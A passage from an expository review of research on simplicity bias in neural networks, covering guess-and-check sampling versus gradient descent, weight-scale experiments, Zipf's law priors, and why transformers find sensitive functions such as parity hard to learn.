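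The number of fitting networks fell steeply on both sides of the peak, so a randomly chosen one would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. The table lists this peak as the score for random sampling, next to the score for a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights and run on the whole training set. All figures are test accuracies in per cent, and guessing gives 10%.

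| Images | Network | 30 examples: random | 30 examples: gradient | 300 examples: random | 300 examples: gradient | 600 examples: random | 600 examples: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
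| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 79.6 |

For the base model on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent shrank from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The advantage was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in every row, though for the deeper model on MNIST it grew from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600. Training on small batches mostly scored lower than training on the whole set, and its advantage with 600 examples ranged from 6.7 to 11.7 points.

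Pakman and colleagues interpret this as a transition in which the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and the architecture's bias emerges as data accumulate. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The gap in accuracy should narrow somewhat as both methods approach 100%. But with 30 examples on MNIST (base model), random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On fashion-MNIST the ratio did fall, from 1.7 to 1.4. In all six rows, random sampling with 600 examples still scored lower than gradient descent with 300, so nothing in this range shows typical networks catching up.

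The amount of data is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the training sets of Yang and colleagues ranged from 40 to 2,500 examples and so overlapped in size with these. The criterion for fitting the data may matter as much. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low training loss, which usually requires raw outputs well away from the decision boundary. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, accepted every network that classified the training data correctly, however narrowly. The closest match in the 2020 experiments also came from a posterior that required raw outputs near −1 or 1. If this difference is the reason, typical networks do well once "fitting" the data requires some of the margin that SGD would otherwise supply. Applying both criteria to the same networks and data could settle this.

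The studies also disagree on the effects of size. Widening the network improved random fits in the Wang-Landau study but made little difference in the guess-and-check experiments. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a much-studied simple model that multiplies several matrices together. They proved that guess and check gets worse with width in this model, where it is in some cases inferior to gradient descent, and that it improves with depth. There may be no answer that holds across architectures.

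### Why guessing can work at all

A short argument shows when guess and check must generalise. Let *p* be the probability that a single guess computes the target function exactly. The chance that a single guess has an error above ε and still fits *m* random examples is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, averaged over training sets. Guess and check returns a bad function only if it draws one before it draws the target, and the chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^*m*/*p*. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

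*m* = (ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/δ))/ε

The same formula, with N in place of 1/*p*, holds for a learner that chooses any fitting function from a fixed list of N functions. Guess and check therefore behaves as if it were choosing from about 1/*p* functions, however many the network can express. It needs at most 1/*p* guesses on average. With *p* = 2^(−30), an error of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives (20.8 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 240 examples, and guess and check needs at most about a billion guesses on average.

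According to Pakman and colleagues, two papers from 2024 developed this view independently of SGD: Berchenko's, which calls the procedure a "naive algorithm", and *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, by Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues. The guarantee is a special case of the idea behind the PAC-Bayes bound, because the target always fits the data, which makes P(U) at least *p*. It doesn't cover the experiments with 32 examples or fewer, since with *m* = 32 and the same error and confidence, *p* would have to be above 80%.

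Buzaglo and colleagues consider targets that a narrow network, the "teacher", can compute. For example, suppose a teacher with 10 hidden units computes the target, and a larger network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and no added constants. Each of the larger network's 785,000 weights is drawn from three values, one of which is zero. This network also computes the target if 10 of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 990 units can be anything, which leaves only 8,840 weights that have to take particular values. So *p* is at least 3^(−8,840), and about 97,000 examples are enough for the guarantee above. If every setting of the weights were counted as a separate function, the same calculation would give 8.6 million examples.

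In this argument, a simple function is one that a small network of the same kind can compute. This is closer to having a short program than to being smooth, as parity shows. For 20-bit inputs, a network with 20 hidden ReLU units and 440 parameters can compute parity by adding the bits and applying a zigzag function to the sum. If each parameter is drawn from 64 suitable values, *p* is at least 2^(−2,640), and guess and check would learn parity to within 10% error from about 18,000 of the roughly one million possible inputs. Under a uniform prior over functions, *p* would be 2^(−1,048,576).

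Posterior sampling may need up to 2^2,640 guesses to meet the guarantee for parity, so the guarantee has no practical use, and gradient descent may be unable to find the same function. Still, the result shows that posterior sampling can generalise on a function as far from smooth as possible, provided the data rule out the smoother alternatives.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias in the parameter-function map and is not a rival explanation. They consider it either tautological or ill-defined as an explanation in its own right, because whether a network predicts well depends on the target as well as on the training set. This criticism is fair. If the labels of half the inputs outside the training set were flipped, the volume of parameters that fit the training set would be unchanged, but most of those parameters would predict badly.

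### The region around a trained network

All these methods estimate what share of the fitting volume predicts well. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and estimate how likely random sampling would be to land in the low-loss region around it. They use a region because any single point has probability zero.

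Such a volume is hard to estimate because it has so many dimensions. One method is to measure how far the region extends from the trained network in random directions. With *d* parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of the *d*th power of that distance. In a million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1% farther adds about 10^4,321 times as much to the average. A few rare directions can therefore contain almost all the volume, and a random sample will probably miss them.

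In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) used volume measurements to study the role of data. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the parameters quickly raise the loss. They found sharp minima that generalise well, but with small training sets these took up so little volume that training was unlikely to find them. Adding data increased their volume relative to the alternatives. This fits the direction of the trend in the Wang-Landau study, and both results suggest that a good function can start with a small share of the posterior and gain share as more examples eliminate competing functions.

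Random guessing has become practical for improving language models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to all the weights of pretrained models and measured how often this improved a model's score on a task such as arithmetic or programming. In a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of changes that helped by a given margin rose steadily with model size. Most successful changes improved performance on some tasks and harmed it on others.

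They then drew many random changes, kept the 50 best and chose each answer by a vote among the resulting models. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computation, although answering questions took 50 times as much computation. Part of the gain came from better-formatted answers, as it did for some of the standard methods.

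None of this worked without pretraining. In a small model that predicts the next value of a signal, Gan and Isola found that random changes to untrained weights had almost no effect on the function. After pretraining on several kinds of signal, similar changes produced many different continuations, some of them close to the correct one. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the continuations varied little. Guessing therefore works here because gradient descent has used data to build a distribution with a high density of good solutions, which is not evidence that the prior of an untrained network has a similarly high density.

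## Making the bias weaker or stronger, 2023 to 2025

Until 2023, the evidence linking simplicity bias in the prior to good generalisation was only correlational. Random networks favoured simple functions and trained networks predicted well, but nobody had changed the strength of the bias and measured the effect on test error. The prior of a ReLU network barely changes with the spread of its initial weights, so some other property of these networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues identify this weakness in earlier work, including their own, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (preprint 2023, Nature Communications 2025). They replaced ReLU with an activation function that let them weaken the bias by changing one number.

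### Driving nearby inputs apart

That function is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. The number is the weight scale σ_w, the standard deviation of the initial weights after allowing for the size of each layer.

When two inputs differ slightly, each layer multiplies the difference by roughly σ_w times the slope of tanh. The slope never exceeds 1, so if σ_w is below 1 the difference shrinks at every layer, and the two inputs end up with nearly the same output. If σ_w is large enough, the network is in the chaotic regime, where the difference grows from layer to layer until the two outputs are nearly unrelated. In an infinitely deep network this regime begins sharply at σ_w = 1. With ten layers the change is gradual, and Mingard and colleagues told a referee that the prior first shifted appreciably at a σ_w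 of about 1.5.

The main experiment used functions of seven bits and a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units. Mingard and colleagues sampled the network's parameters 10^8 times for weight scales from 1 to 8. At a scale of 1, the prior looked like that of a ReLU network. As the scale rose, the probability of a function fell less steeply with its Lempel-Ziv complexity.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks classified all 64 correctly, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for target functions of varying complexity. On simple targets, the networks with a scale of 8 made far more errors than those with a scale of 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance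 on any target.

With a scale of 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, while with a scale of 8, training usually found functions more complex than the target.

### Why a slightly weaker bias does so much harm

The chaotic network still has a strong simplicity bias in its prior. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at a scale of 8 the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The network fails because there are so many complex functions.

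About 2^K functions have complexity K, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. Suppose each of them has a probability of about 2^(−*a*K), where *a* is the slope in the simplicity bias bound. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−*a*K) = 2^((1−*a*)K)

If *a* = 1, the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat, so a random network is as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. If *a* = 0.8, each function of complexity 20 is still 2^64 times as probable as each function of complexity 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so the network is 2^16 (about 65,000) times as likely to compute one of those. The table gives the same calculation for other slopes, taking 128 bits as the highest complexity.

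| Slope *a* | Probability of complexity 100 relative to complexity 20 | Share of random networks within 20 bits of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 256 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 65,536 | 94% |
| 0 (all functions equally likely) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 99.9999% |

In this idealised picture, 10^25 corresponds to a slope of about two thirds. The average probability is 2^(−128), so even the simplest functions would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14). A sample of 10^8 draws would almost certainly produce none of them.

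The simplicity bias bound sets only an upper limit on each function's probability, so it doesn't imply that P(K) is flat. Mingard and colleagues measured P(K), using Lempel-Ziv complexity in place of K. It was nearly flat at a scale of 1 and heavily concentrated on complex functions at a scale of 8. For P(K) to be flat, the preference for simple functions has to be strong enough to offset how few of them there are.

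### A cap on complexity

In classical learning theory, one prevents overfitting by restricting the functions a learner can choose. Mingard and colleagues compared this restriction with a built-in bias by discarding every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. They used 100 training inputs and applied the limit to both kinds of network and to the learner with no bias.

With a limit below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. All three had their lowest test error when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Above that, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to the limit, as predicted by the bound for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of functions. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the length of the list, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to the bound with 100 examples. For the network with a scale of 1,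 raising the limit made almost no difference, because it hardly ever found the complex functions that the limit would have excluded. In 10,000 samples, it found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the network with a scale of 8 found none below about 70. The strong bias therefore served as a limit that could be used without knowing the target's complexity in advance.

### Predicting what training finds

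The same picture gives a prediction for trained networks. As in the PAC-Bayes argument, a function with error ε fits *m* random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^*m*. For each complexity K, Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the result by the prior:

P(K | training set) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^*m*

With 64 examples, the second factor is 0.61 for a function with one mistake among the 128 inputs, 0.08 for five mistakes and 0.00002 for twenty. Functions with few mistakes tend to be about as complex as the target, so the factor peaks near the target's complexity, and more data makes the peak sharper. The factor depends only on the target and the amount of data, and P(K) depends only on the network.

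The predictions agreed well with the complexities of the functions SGD found, for three targets, several training set sizes and both weight scales. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five changed little. This is good evidence that the prior shapes the outcome of training in this system, but it is coarse. The formula predicts the learned function's complexity but not which function it will be, and it treats all functions of a given complexity as if they fitted as well as the best five.

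### What else the weight scale changes

The weight scale also affects training itself, as Peleg and Hein had found with ReLU networks on small sets of images. ReLU networks are a useful control because their prior hardly depends on the scale. In reply to a referee, Mingard and colleagues reported that ReLU networks with large initial weights still generalised well when trained with cross-entropy, the loss used in the main experiment, which penalises low probability on the correct label. This supports their explanation. But with a squared loss, larger weights harmed ReLU networks as well as tanh networks. The prior can't explain the harm to the ReLU networks, so weight scale can harm generalisation in more than one way.

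Training can also undo the manipulation. Mingard notes in his 2025 thesis that a strong penalty on large weights could pull a network from the chaotic regime back towards the ordered one. The prior at the initial weight scale would then describe the trained network poorly.

The experiment also does not separate two senses of "simple", smooth and compressible. In the chaotic regime, small differences between inputs grow, so raising the weight scale directly makes functions less smooth. Their Lempel-Ziv complexity rises too, but the experiment does not vary program length while holding smoothness fixed. The results therefore show that weakening the combined preference harms generalisation, but not which part of it matters.

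The tests on images raise the same issue. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with two, five or ten hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Larger weights and more layers, which both make a network more chaotic, led to more errors. They measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images close to a decision boundary. Doubling the weight scale from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer network made high ratios much more probable in the prior. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, the advantage of the smaller scale shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets. But the critical sample ratio measures smoothness, so these results provide little evidence about short programs.

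### The referees' objections

In the referee reports and replies published by Nature Communications, one referee called a network with seven input bits and ten layers of 40 units "extremely unrealistic" and wanted the title to limit the claim to such networks. Mingard and colleagues replied by comparing their system to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets pointing up or down that physicists use to understand real magnets. The small network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, so the puzzle of why it usually doesn't remains. They also pointed out that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar posteriors.

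The referee still opposed publication. Mingard and colleagues then added an experiment with 128 input bits, for which there are 2^(2^128) possible functions. An ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger weights did not generalise at all.

These replies explain why a network that could overfit does not. They give less reason to think that the same bias accounts for most of what large modern networks can do. Mingard and colleagues themselves write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the optimiser introduces.

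Another referee asked what was new. Infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which predict from a matrix of similarities between inputs. Theorists can already calculate how well kernel methods generalise. Any such matrix has characteristic patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a weight called an eigenvalue. The error is low if a few eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues can describe the target.

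Mingard and colleagues answered that this theory gives the error for a particular kernel and target but does not explain why the two match. Explaining the match also requires considering the functions that the learner could have found but didn't. Their calculation does this by comparing how fast the number of functions grows and how fast their probability falls. The referee accepted this answer and recommended publication. The answer is reasonable, though it explains the match only if real data are simple in the same sense as the functions the network favours.

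### Architectures that prefer complex functions

Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias but not strengthen it much. Lowering the weight scale below 1 left P(K) roughly flat. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues varied many more parts of the network in *Neural Redshift* (2024). They evaluated networks with two inputs and random weights on a grid of 64 by 64 points, which produced a greyscale picture of each function. They measured the picture's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that add up to it, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

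| Effect on the complexity of random networks | Components |
|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar functions, small weights, layer normalisation, residual connections |
| None | Width, size of the added constants |
| Higher | Tanh, sine and Gaussian functions, large weights, depth, multiplying internal values together |

Layer normalisation rescales the values within a layer to a standard spread, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as depth and weight scale increased. Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, and that this level is low in common networks because of the components engineers have chosen.

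They also built a network with no preference for any frequency by making its parameters the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of waves. With random parameters, its output looked like white noise. In a test reported in the supplement to *Neural Redshift*, this network learned the brightness of 40% of the pixels in a photograph perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked random. Training it by gradient descent, as other networks are trained, did not supply the missing bias.

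On the dispute about guess and check, Teney and colleagues report that they could reproduce the results of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss, but not with this network, which has no frequency bias. A network with random parameters that fit the data predicts well only if its architecture gives simple functions for most random parameters.

The starting point of training could still have been the real cause, since a network that starts with a simple function might stay near it. The supplement describes a test in which ReLU networks learned a rapidly varying pattern and then a slowly varying one. The rapid variations persisted at first but disappeared with enough training, so the architecture's bias eventually outweighed the starting point.

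In another test, shuffling the trained weights within each layer returned ReLU networks to low complexity, while tanh networks kept some of their complexity. The complexity evidently comes from the arrangement of the weights in ReLU networks, and partly from the size of the weights in tanh networks. This may be why large weights alone are enough to make random tanh networks complex.

The results extend to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from an untrained GPT-2 model, using new random weights for each. The sequences were fairly compressible, more so with ReLU activations and less so with tanh or sine.

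### Tasks that need a different bias

If networks generalise because their bias suits the data, a bias towards less simple functions should help on less simple tasks. Teney and colleagues tested this with lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The network had to decide whether dividing a list's sum by M left a remainder of at most M/2. They used M = 10, 7 and 4. With a smaller M, the correct answer changes more often as the sum grows.

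ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three cases but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other nonlinear functions solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier in front of each one, and the best multiplier increased as M fell. Other functions failed whatever the multiplier, so the right level of complexity is not enough for a network to generalise. The task also partly separates the two readings of "simple", because a short program solves it for any M, yet ReLU networks failed on the versions whose output changes most often.

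Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the nonlinear function from data. They described it by its heights at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with this function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the heights to reduce the error on held-out data. Repeating this with new weights and data splits gave a function that others could reuse. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output moves up and down along straight lines between training examples.

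On four standard sets of images, the learned functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that engineers already use widely. On other tasks, the learned functions did better and led to more complex networks:

- When the network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, accuracy rose with complexity, although the images were the same.
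- On 16 sets of tabular data, such as records of electricity prices, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees. Learned functions closed the gap. A separate learned function for each column of the table did best, and sometimes beat the trees.
- On images that combined a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which indicated the label, ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit. A learned function could shift them towards the photograph, though with long training they came to rely mainly on the digit again.
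- In modular addition, networks often show "grokking", which means they fit the training data early and generalise only much later. A learned function that resembled a sine wave made them generalise about ten times sooner.

Teney and colleagues also learned a single activation function for 22 arithmetic tasks at once. Networks using it averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for networks using ReLU.

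Higher complexity does not explain all of these gains. The outer loop optimised test performance, not complexity, so it could also improve other aspects of the bias. On one set of images, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same complexity. The sine wave suits modular addition because both repeat at regular intervals, and a single complexity score does not capture this similarity.

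In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tried to adjust the bias in much larger networks. They took versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and either smoothed the ReLU functions or rescaled the layer normalisation. They found no consistent effect using a measure similar to Teney and colleagues', based on how the output changes between two images, so they compared the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail in images instead. In one model, smoothing raised the ratio of the two sensitivities from 1.59 to 2.42.

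Models with a stronger bias on this measure did better on images unlike their training data, while those with a weaker bias better resisted small changes that an attacker had designed to fool that particular model. But sensitivity to coarse detail is a different property from smoothness of the function. The supplement to *Neural Redshift* warns against confusing the two, because fine detail in an image means sharp edges, whereas high frequency in a function means that similar images often get different labels. The CLIP results show that the best bias depends on the task, but they do not directly test the bias in the earlier experiments.

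### Why a good prior should follow Zipf's law

Mingard's thesis restates the cancellation without a measure of complexity. If about 2^K functions have complexity K and simpler functions are more probable, a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K. A probability of 2^(−K) is then about 1/rank, which is Zipf's law. With a slope *a*, the probability falls as 1/rank^*a*. Mingard shows that the universal prior also approaches Zipf's law for complex strings, apart from slowly varying factors.

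The law fitted all but the few most probable functions in every type of network he tested, including convolutional networks and transformers. In one set of tests, each function was a labelling of 20 inputs. There are about a million such labellings, so 10^8 draws could cover them all, and the law held almost to the end of the ranking. This is stronger evidence than the first fit of Zipf's law to seven-bit functions, because most of that earlier fit was extrapolation.

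Mingard then asks how well a learner can do with a flatter prior. Suppose it samples from the posterior and fits every training example, and that the training set contains a share *q* of all the inputs. Give it the best possible ranking, with the target first and every other function in order of its closeness to the target. For *a* below 1 and a large number of inputs, the thesis proves that the test error ε is still at least the solution of

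ln(1/ε − 1) = *a* ln(1/((1 − *q*)ε) − 1)

If the learner trains on half of the inputs, this gives a minimum error of about 0.2% for *a* = 0.9, 5% for *a* = 0.8 and 29% for *a* = 0.5. At *a* = 1 the minimum is zero. The minimum is above zero when *a* is below 1 for the same reason as in the calculation with complexity. The number of functions that fit the training set but are wrong on a given share of the other inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and their probabilities fall too slowly to offset this growth.

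The argument against steeper priors is weaker. For a learner that has to fit every example, the minimum error with the best ranking is also zero for every *a* above 1. Mingard's proof concerns a learner designed for data with some wrong labels. With a steep enough prior, such a learner treats real patterns as noise, and for exponentially many targets its training error is higher than the rate of wrong labels it was designed for.

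He tested the flatter case with ten-layer tanh networks on MNIST images in two classes. As the weight scale rose, the exponent *a* fell towards zero and the test error grew. The errors lay between the theoretical minimum and an approximate PAC-Bayes bound, although he had to guess the target's rank to calculate the bound.

A prior can follow Zipf's law and still not help with prediction. In an infinitely deep network, the outputs for every pair of different inputs become equally correlated. If that correlation is at least 1/2, the prior follows Zipf's law closely but contains no information about which inputs resemble each other. On the same images, fully connected, convolutional and residual networks all followed the law, but the order of the functions from most to least probable differed between them.

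## The evidence that simple means smooth, 2023 to 2026

Two networks can both follow Zipf's law and still have quite different top-ranked functions. To tell whether functions rank highly because they are smooth or because they have short programs, researchers need functions that are simple in one sense and complex in the other. The table compares five functions of seven bits.

| Function | Instructions | Words | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Average sensitivity | Highest frequency | Input bits in shortest DNF |
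|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Return 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | Return the first bit | 4 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | Return 1 if most bits are 1 | 7 | 70 | 2.19 | 7 | 140 |
| Parity | Return the sum of the bits modulo 2 | 8 | 91 | 7 | 7 | 448 |
| Random | Look up the answer in this table | 7, plus 128 digits | about 145 | about 3.5 | usually 7 | about 130 |

The Lempel-Ziv column gives the measure that Mingard and colleagues used, computed on the 128 outputs listed in order. Average sensitivity is the number of the seven input bits that change the output when flipped, averaged over all inputs. The last column gives the total number of times input bits appear in the shortest DNF. The table gives typical values for the random function.

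Parity is the decisive row because it is simple to describe but not smooth. Its instructions are hardly longer than those for majority. Its outputs, which begin 0110100110010110, follow the Thue-Morse sequence, in which each new stretch repeats everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped, so they compress well, and increasingly so as the truth table grows. Yet parity is twice as sensitive as a random function. Its 64-term DNF is also as long as a DNF can be, because each term can cover only one input. A term that covered two would also cover some pair of neighbouring inputs, which always have opposite parity.

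### A function as a sum of parities

The highest-frequency column comes from the Fourier expansion, which splits a sound into pure tones. For Boolean functions, the pure tones are parities. Write every bit, and the output, as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The parity of a group of bits is then simply their product, because each −1 reverses the sign. Any function of *n* bits equals exactly one weighted sum of such products, with one product for each of the 2^*n* possible groups. The frequency of a product is the number of bits in it. For the majority of three bits, the sum is

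maj(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

The squares of the weights always add up to 1, so each square is a share of the total. Here three quarters of the total is at frequency 1 and one quarter is at frequency 3.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard identity that links this expansion to smoothness. A function's average sensitivity equals the average frequency of its terms, with each term counted in proportion to its squared weight. For the majority of three bits, that is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Smooth functions are therefore nearly the same as low-frequency functions when frequency is averaged this way. The highest frequency can be misleading because it ignores how much weight each term has. The majority of seven bits includes the product of all seven, so its highest frequency equals that of parity, but this product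 has only about 10% of the total squared weight, while single bits have 68%.

### Which column matches what networks do

No learner can beat chance on the unseen outputs of a random function, so the baseline is 50% accuracy. On parity, a learner that preferred short programs should easily beat this baseline, while one that preferred smooth functions should fall below it.

Mingard ran this test in his thesis on a small two-layer network with seven inputs and weights of −1, 0 or 1, built so that each hidden unit acts as one term of a DNF. He sampled weight settings that fit 16 to 96 of the 128 possible inputs. The network eventually learned parities of up to four of the seven bits. It never did better than chance on parities of six or seven bits, and for the parity of all seven, more training data lowered test accuracy.

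A preference for smoothness would have this effect. With 96 training examples, an unseen input has on average more than five of its seven neighbours in the training set, all with the opposite label. A learner biased towards giving neighbours the same label will get nearly every unseen input wrong, and each additional example adds misleading neighbours.

Mingard's own explanation refers to short formulas. If the training data are the first four entries of the table for four-bit parity, 0110, the shortest DNF that fits them is the parity of the last two bits. It repeats 0110 four times and gets a third of the other twelve entries right. If the training data are the first eight entries, the shortest DNF is the parity of the last three bits, which gets all of the other eight wrong.

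Parity can have a very low prior probability in the same kind of network. With four inputs and eight hidden units, the network computes parity only when each unit encodes a different one of the eight terms in parity's DNF. The terms can be assigned to the units in 8! ways, out of 3^32 possible weight settings, so parity has a probability of about 2 × 10^(−11). The average probability of a four-bit function is 1/65,536, about 700,000 times higher.

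Program length and Lempel-Ziv complexity both fail this test because they rank parity as simpler than a random function. The DNF column correctly ranks parity as more complex than a random function, but it also ranks majority as slightly more complex than a random function, although a single unit with equal weights can compute majority. Only average sensitivity puts all five functions in the order expected from these results: constant, first bit, majority, random, parity.

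### Which frequencies come first, and which are likely

This preference has two versions, and the early work on frequencies contains both. According to Mingard's thesis, Rahaman and colleagues showed in 2018 that standard deep networks fit the low frequencies in a target function much sooner than the high ones. This tendency, known as spectral bias, concerns the order in which a network learns the parts of a function.

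The other version concerns the network before training. Yang and Salman calculated in 2019 how strongly wide networks favour each frequency on Boolean inputs. For random networks, they used a matrix of similarities that determines how large each parity's weight tends to be in the output. For training, they used a different matrix, the neural tangent kernel, which determines how fast the error at each frequency falls. In ordinary ReLU networks, both the typical weight and the speed of learning decline as the frequency rises.

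The order of learning alone does not determine which function a network ends up with. A network that learns parity last still learns it if the training set contains all 128 inputs. The order matters when several functions fit the training data and training stops at the first fit. A prior directly affects the choice among fitting functions, provided that training roughly follows it.

Researchers at the time often used smoothness as a stand-in for simplicity in general. In their 2019 paper on perceptrons, Mingard and colleagues called it a tractable proxy but "clearly a very rough measure" of Kolmogorov complexity.

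### Transformers and recurrent networks

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that reads tokens one at a time, using the same rule at each step to update a stored state. A transformer processes all positions at once and uses attention to give each position a weighted average of information from the others. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared the two on strings of bits. They divided average sensitivity by the length of the string, so that parity scores 1 and a random function scores about 0.5.

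The first experiments used untrained networks. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 and strings of 20 bits, nearly all random transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs were much more sensitive, though still below 0.5. With the smaller initial weights that engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and that of transformers was somewhat lower. The sensitivity of transformers fell further with greater width and longer strings, while LSTMs stayed sensitive even at 200 bits.

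One in 30,000 random LSTMs computed the parity of five bits, while the chance for a function drawn uniformly is less than one in two billion. None of 10 million random transformers computed parity. If it were as common in transformers as in LSTMs, more than 300 of them should have computed it. The sample is too small to show that parity is rarer in transformers than among uniformly drawn functions, because 10 million uniform draws would almost certainly have missed it too.

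Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Because the labels had no pattern, any regularity in the learned function must come from the learner. Sensitivity rose during training in both, as spectral bias would suggest. Once both had fitted the data, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

The most informative comparison used 30,000 labelled strings of 40 bits and two targets, the parity of all 40 bits and a sparse parity of only four of them. Sparse parity needs a longer program, because it has to specify which four bits count, out of 91,390 possible sets. But it is far smoother, with a score of 0.1 compared with 1 for full parity. Transformers learned the sparse parity but failed on the full one. LSTMs learned the full parity easily, but on the sparse one they fitted all the training data and did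 little better than chance on new strings.

The transformers thus succeeded on the smoother target and failed on the one with the shorter program. The LSTMs failed in a different way. They fitted the data with the wrong function, which shows a bias towards some fitting functions over others. The transformers struggled even to fit the data for full parity, so they may have been unable to find a solution. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers learn sparse parities.

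They also report two results that do not support their hypothesis. On sparse tasks with strings of varying length, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well. When they trained both on film reviews, the transformers did not learn less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

Hahn and Rofin proved that sensitivity itself makes functions hard for transformers. Attention works by averaging, so if a position averages over *n* others, changing one of them shifts the average by only about 1/*n*. A transformer can compute the first bit by concentrating its attention there, but parity depends equally on every bit, so the network must amplify that tiny shift into a full reversal of the output.

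Layer normalisation can supply the necessary amplification, because dividing values by a very small spread makes small differences large. Hahn and Rofin showed that the average square of this amplification, multiplied by a constant that grows with the size of the weights, must be at least about

average sensitivity / √(*n* ln *n*)

The requirement grows almost as fast as √*n* for parity, whose average sensitivity is *n*, but does not grow for majority, whose average sensitivity is proportional to √*n*.

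Strong amplification makes the network fragile, because a slight change to the parameters also changes the small spread by which the network divides. The main theorem measures this fragility. Add a small random change to all the parameters of a transformer that outputs +1 or −1, and take the average squared change in its output. For long enough inputs, however small the change, this is at least

(average sensitivity)/*n* − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width)

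For parity in a wide network, the bound approaches 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. A tiny change to the parameters can therefore make the network no better at parity than that constant output. It follows that highly sensitive transformers take up little volume in parameter space, which would explain why the random transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues tend to compute functions of low sensitivity.

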